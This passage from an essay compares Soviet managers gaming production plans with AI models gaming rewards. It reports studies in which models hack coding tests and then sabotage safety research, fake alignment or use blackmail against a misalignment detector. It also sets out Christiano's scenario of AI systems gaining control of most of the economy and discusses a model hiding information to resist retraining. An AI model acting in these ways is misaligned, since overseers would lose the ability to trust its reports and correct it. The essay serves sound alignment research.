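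The model needn't want the reward or know that it exists. If the developers stop giving rewards after ten rounds, it will still cheat 99 percent of the time, because its parameters don't change. This may help explain why the models in Roth and colleagues' text games cheated even though they gained nothing by winning.

The size of a reward can also matter less in training a model than the size of a bonus matters to a director. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by how widely the rewards vary. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, and so do rewards of 1,000, 0, 0 and 0, whereas a director would notice a bonus a thousand times larger. If all four attempts earn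 the same reward, the results are all zero and the model stops changing. Other algorithms do respond to the size of the reward, but they too can reinforce only what the model does. They can't reinforce a trick the model never tries, whereas a director can weigh up a fraud without ever having tried one.

Effort is another difference. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, while developers can in principle give an AI agent a reward function that leaves it no reason to shirk. A firm would then not need much of the monitoring it uses on people. But they warn economists against simply relabelling the humans in their models as AI, because nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising.

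The contrast with managers isn't absolute. Like a manager, a language model already has dispositions before anyone rewards it for completing tasks, because it has been trained to predict human text. The Soviet hierarchy also promoted directors who met the plan, including some who had met it by lying. If successful liars rose faster than honest directors, the proportion of liars near the top would have grown, much as cheating does in the table, even if no individual had changed.

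### What kept managers in check

Harrison's "fundamental problem of command" is that an agent may shirk or steal after receiving an advance. In Harrison's game, long-term obedience is worth *w*/(1 − δ), which rises with the wage *w* and with the weight δ that the agent puts on the future. Theft is worth *p* × *q*, where *q* is the agent's share of the private venture and *p* is the chance of receiving it from the other thieves.

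With a wage of 100 and δ of 0.5, obedience is worth 200 to the agent. If the private share is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, theft is worth 100, so the agent obeys. If *p* rises to 0.3, theft is worth 300, so the agent steals.

Several Soviet policies make sense as ways to keep *p* low. Unauthorised deals were crimes, so someone whose partner cheated couldn't go to court. People could still trade favours with close acquaintances, but large or long-distance deals required trust between strangers. Secrecy made it harder for buyers and sellers to find each other or check what they heard. Similar safeguards might not work on AI agents. Hadfield and Koh note that such agents might be able to read one another's source code and act on what they find. In theory, this lets two agents cooperate even in a one-off game where each would normally gain by betraying the other. For such agents, *p* could be close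 to 1.

The authorities also advanced resources in instalments and checked progress at each stage, so a disobedient manager had less time to do damage. From 1931 they added extra payments for high effort, and they used dismissal and forced labour against people they considered disloyal. But they couldn't aim these rewards and penalties accurately, because output in the 1930s and 1940s depended so much on outside events that punishment for shirking was nearly random. AI developers can judge a model by far more results, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a faulty measure. If luck moves each result by about 20 percent, the average of a manager's 12 monthly results will typically be off by about 6 percent, and the average of a model's 10,000 attempts by 0.2 percent.

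Besides using pay, punishment and replacement, Soviet leaders tried to make people want what the state wanted. Harrison describes how they did this through schools, newspapers, admission rites for party members and "boards of shame" for bad citizens. They had some success. Many people still favoured state ownership of basic industries and guaranteed jobs after they emigrated or the system collapsed. In Harrison's game, an agent with a loyal Soviet identity saves effort worth *e* by shirking but also loses something, which we can call *g*. If *g* is greater than *e*, the agent obeys even in a single encounter.

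This took years and was expensive, and it could create loyalty to the wrong group. Stalin came to distrust the armed forces' *esprit de corps* and set out to destroy it in 1937. No planner could increase one director's *g*, test the result and copy it to every factory. Developers try to do roughly this with a model, and they can return to an earlier version if the result is worse.

Managers had one advantage over most models in training, which was that they could argue. Harrison extends the game to allow an agent to spend *c* on making the case for a better plan. If the leader accepts, with probability *b*, the agent's pay rises from *w*₁ to *w*₂ and the leader refunds *c*. Lobbying is worthwhile for the agent when

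*b*(*w*₂ − *w*₁) > (1 − *b*)*c*.

If a pay rise is worth 20, the chance of success is 40 percent and failure costs 5, the agent's expected gain from speaking up is 8 and the expected loss is 3, so the agent speaks up. The leader gains by listening if the original order was probably a mistake and a better one would be worth much more. Jose and Stastny's training tasks offered no option to speak up. The tasks were coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and only cheating earned the reward. Developers could reduce the pressure to cheat by also rewarding a model for correctly reporting that a test is broken.

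### Terms that nobody writes down

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people don't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. People also leave some questions open until they know more. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers omit things from reward functions for much the same reasons, so misspecification is largely unavoidable.

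Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a developer trains a robot to carry boxes across an empty room and rewards it only for moving boxes. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot will knock it over. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes will walk around the vase. The mover might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed, so the contract has an implied term against breaking it.

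Soviet plans were incomplete contracts too, and they show that knowing the implied terms isn't enough to make someone follow them. A director who made useless nails knew that nails should be useful, and the *Krokodil* cartoon is funny because everyone else knew it too. But customers usually had to take what they got, and superiors rewarded tonnage, so the director lost very little by ignoring the implied term. Some unwritten norms also worked against the written rules. For example, officials tolerated illegal deals that helped a factory meet its plan.

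Today's language models resemble these directors more than the box-carrying robot. The robot had no information about vases, whereas models have learned from a great deal of writing about what people consider acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, called the flaw in the Wordle program a critical exploit and then used it. A fine or a bad reputation has no obvious effect on a model, so the remaining restraint is something like the mover's shame, which training would have to supply.

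Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think an AI system would have to work out which norms apply where it is, as people do, rather than rely on a fixed list that developers build in. For example, if a robot breaks a vase while carrying boxes of equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care, unless the vase is sacred to those patients.

They also consider a standard economic answer to incomplete contracts, which is to give ownership to whoever makes the most important decisions the contract doesn't cover. An owner has a reason to care about every result that affects the business. The equivalent for an AI would be to reward it for wider results as well as its own task. For example, a program that labels photographs on a social network could also lose reward when the company gets bad publicity, which would penalise an offensive label that the task's own score missed. But publicity is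 still a proxy, so the program could protect its reward by making errors that nobody reports.

### Whether a cleverer agent costs more

The economist Robin Hanson thinks decades of economic research on human agents should reassure people worried about AI. His post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to achieve than other goals. In this scenario, companies increase profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Some AI systems also come to seek influence for its own sake. Eventually many automated systems fail together, and people can't regain control.

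Hanson treats this as a claim about *agency rents*, the extra income that agents earn because their principals can't see everything they know and do, and about the value that principals lose for the same reason. He thinks it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the size of the activity. If an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 20 of it, the principal might lose 40 when an agent produces 200. The principal would still keep twice as much, 160 instead of 80. Delegation would become disastrous only if the losses grew much faster than output.

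Hanson reports that economists have found many things that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and agents who can easily coordinate. They haven't found that smarter agents make them worse. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are usually modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that more capable advisers would, on average, leave the child worse off. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

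The Soviet economy is a hard test for Hanson because it had many of these problems at once. Managers hid what they knew, results were noisy, and farms, buyers and officials coordinated their lies. Output still grew for decades, which supports him. But some principals ended up worse off than if they had delegated nothing. Ryazan's campaign destroyed herds that would have supplied meat for years. The state also had to keep paying for inspectors, bonuses, police and propaganda. Harrison suggests the system collapsed when it could no longer sustain these costs. If so, the losses stayed limited only while the leadership could pay to limit them.

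Christiano answers that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and AI systems end up controlling 600 of it. People have 400, four times what they had before, but they no longer control most of the economy. AI systems could have built up that share through ordinary rents. The greatest harm comes later, if the systems use their influence against people, and that harm is separate from any losses on the tasks people delegated to them.

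Soviet leaders also worried about losing power to others in the regime. Stalin purged the army's leadership because he feared that powerful officers might act together against him, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in 1964. A model of shirking leaves out both dangers. Hanson agrees that AI systems might save their earnings and eventually control most capital, but treats this as a separate and familiar concern.

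The economic models also very rarely include an agent who reasons better than the principal, a gap that matters for Hanson's argument. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a sophisticated firm whose contracts exploit a customer's mistakes. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so they can't show how often an agent will think of a harmful action that the principal hasn't considered. A few models include such surprises, but their results follow almost directly from their assumptions. For example, if the employer in a model doesn't know that a worker can raise this month's results by reducing next year's, the worker does so and the employer loses.

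Hanson calls objections of this sort generic excuses, since no literature can cover every combination of assumptions. He is right that a gap in the models isn't evidence of danger, but models also provide no evidence of safety if they assume that unforeseen actions never happen. The Soviet archives record many such actions. For example, Moscow apparently didn't foresee that Ryazan's farms would buy back meat and submit it again.

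The Soviet archives are less useful for studying differences in intelligence. They show what happens when agents have better information and more staff than their principals, but the people on both sides were about equally intelligent. An official who read an honest account of the meat scheme could understand it at once, but a much more capable AI might make a plan that an engineer couldn't understand even if it were described honestly.

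The models also take the agent's preferences as given. That assumption suits a company that buys access to an AI model, because it can write instructions, restrict the model's tools or switch to a competitor, but it usually can't remake the model. A reply to Hanson's post makes a similar point and cites *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023). In that paper, Phelps and Ranson found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple shopping task. Those AI models are now old, but customers are still in a similar position. A developer can change the preferences through training, so the important question is what else changes when a reward reinforces cheating.

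### Whether learning to cheat affects other behaviour

Training a language model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead it to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws. When a user then described marital problems, the model suggested hiring an assassin. By contrast, a director who inflates a production figure doesn't necessarily become more willing to frame a colleague.

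In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported the same effect from reward hacking. As Jose and Stastny describe the study, the team used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the training instructions described the hacking as acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*, the models still learned to hack but didn't develop the other misconduct.

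Jose and Stastny replicated the main result with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. It could end the program before the tests ran or write in the expected answers. They measured misconduct in three ways. First, another AI model held conversations with Llama designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge scored them on eight scales. Second, Llama was put in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that would detect misalignment. Third, it worked for a trading firm and could expand its own role by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague. The overall score averaged all ten measures, and a higher score meant more misconduct.

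In runs where the model learned to hack, it hacked on nearly every problem by the end and scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misconduct. Misconduct rose as the hacking began, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. When the instructions allowed hacking, the hacking models scored about the same as models that hadn't learned to hack. This effect may not hold everywhere, since a separate replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested.

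Permission presumably helps because of what the model has already learned from human writing, which Jose and Stastny think links reward hacking with misalignment in general. If so, rewarding cheating strengthens the behaviour of an untrustworthy assistant when the cheating is forbidden, but something closer to following instructions when it is permitted. The Soviet authorities drew a similar line when they tolerated corruption that served the plan and punished theft. But their tolerance worked by lowering the manager's risk, so it mattered only while it lasted, whereas permission during training affects how the model behaves later, when nobody is giving it permission.

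Jose and Stastny then tested whether they could give a model the permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The training seemed to instil this view, as the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacked answers. But after the same reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

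Four runs used the documents and five did not. If the documents made no difference, the four runs that used them would get the four highest scores by chance only once in 126 times. The documents had made the model more willing to disrupt monitoring before the reinforcement learning began, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers excluded the test for this.

In another experiment, about 19,000 training documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The original model's ethical reasoning didn't change much when reinforcement learning taught it to hack, but a model trained on these documents became much more likely to give consequence-based answers once it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents at this scale can add a link between two traits more easily than it can break one the model already has.

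These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and developers train their own models on far more material. Still, they are a reason for caution about asking a model what it believes. Soviet schooling had a similar problem, since a citizen could recite the right values and still steal. The model in Jose and Stastny's experiment did more than recite. Its approval of hacking held up under challenge and carried over to related questions, but that approval still didn't predict what further training would do.

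### Whether developers can train the fault out

In *Alignment and distrust*, Reece (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalisation "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment". He means that models may fail to carry the values reinforced in training over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to improve generalisation in older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

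| Extra training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

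(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Examples of the right action helped only a little until they also explained the reasons for it. Even then, training on situations like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, in which another AI model probed for a wider range of problems. In the advice examples, which were much less like the test, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give advice. These examples produced the same improvement on the test with far less text, and the best overall result in an audit. Anthropic had seen that its released model Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them.

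A developer that looked only at the test would have thought the fault was fixed. It would also no longer have been able to use the test to detect misbehaviour that persisted elsewhere. The Texarkana contractors damaged their test in the same way by teaching pupils the answers.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents than Jose and Stastny did. They trained models on texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. In another, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas Jose and Stastny's later training rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would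 stop a model from learning to hack in tasks that encourage it. Training on such documents may help a model behave well in new situations without protecting it from later training that, like a bad bonus scheme, rewards the wrong behaviour.

Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one team's summary of its experience, not a new experiment, but it suggests that the success of the advice examples isn't typical.

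Developers may also not know what to retrain, whereas a ministry replacing a dishonest director would know whom it was removing. Companies often train a new model on answers written by an older one. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing the answers that display a bad habit often works badly as a way to prevent it. They studied traits of Google's Gemini that included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the questions and answers didn't. They still can't say which features of the remaining text pass the traits on.

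Researchers are trying to measure these influences more precisely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, researchers now discuss this question mostly in qualitative terms.

A capable model might also interfere with its own retraining. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that expected a change in its reward function could withhold information to prevent it. The system would resemble the manager who hides capacity from the planners, but it would be protecting its current goals rather than next year's bonus.

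There is also good evidence that retraining can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't trained for, to longer behavioural audits and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Public tests could already measure the ten faults, so the agents had a reliable score to improve. Before developers could use this approach on a fault that nobody has learned to measure, they would need a better test.
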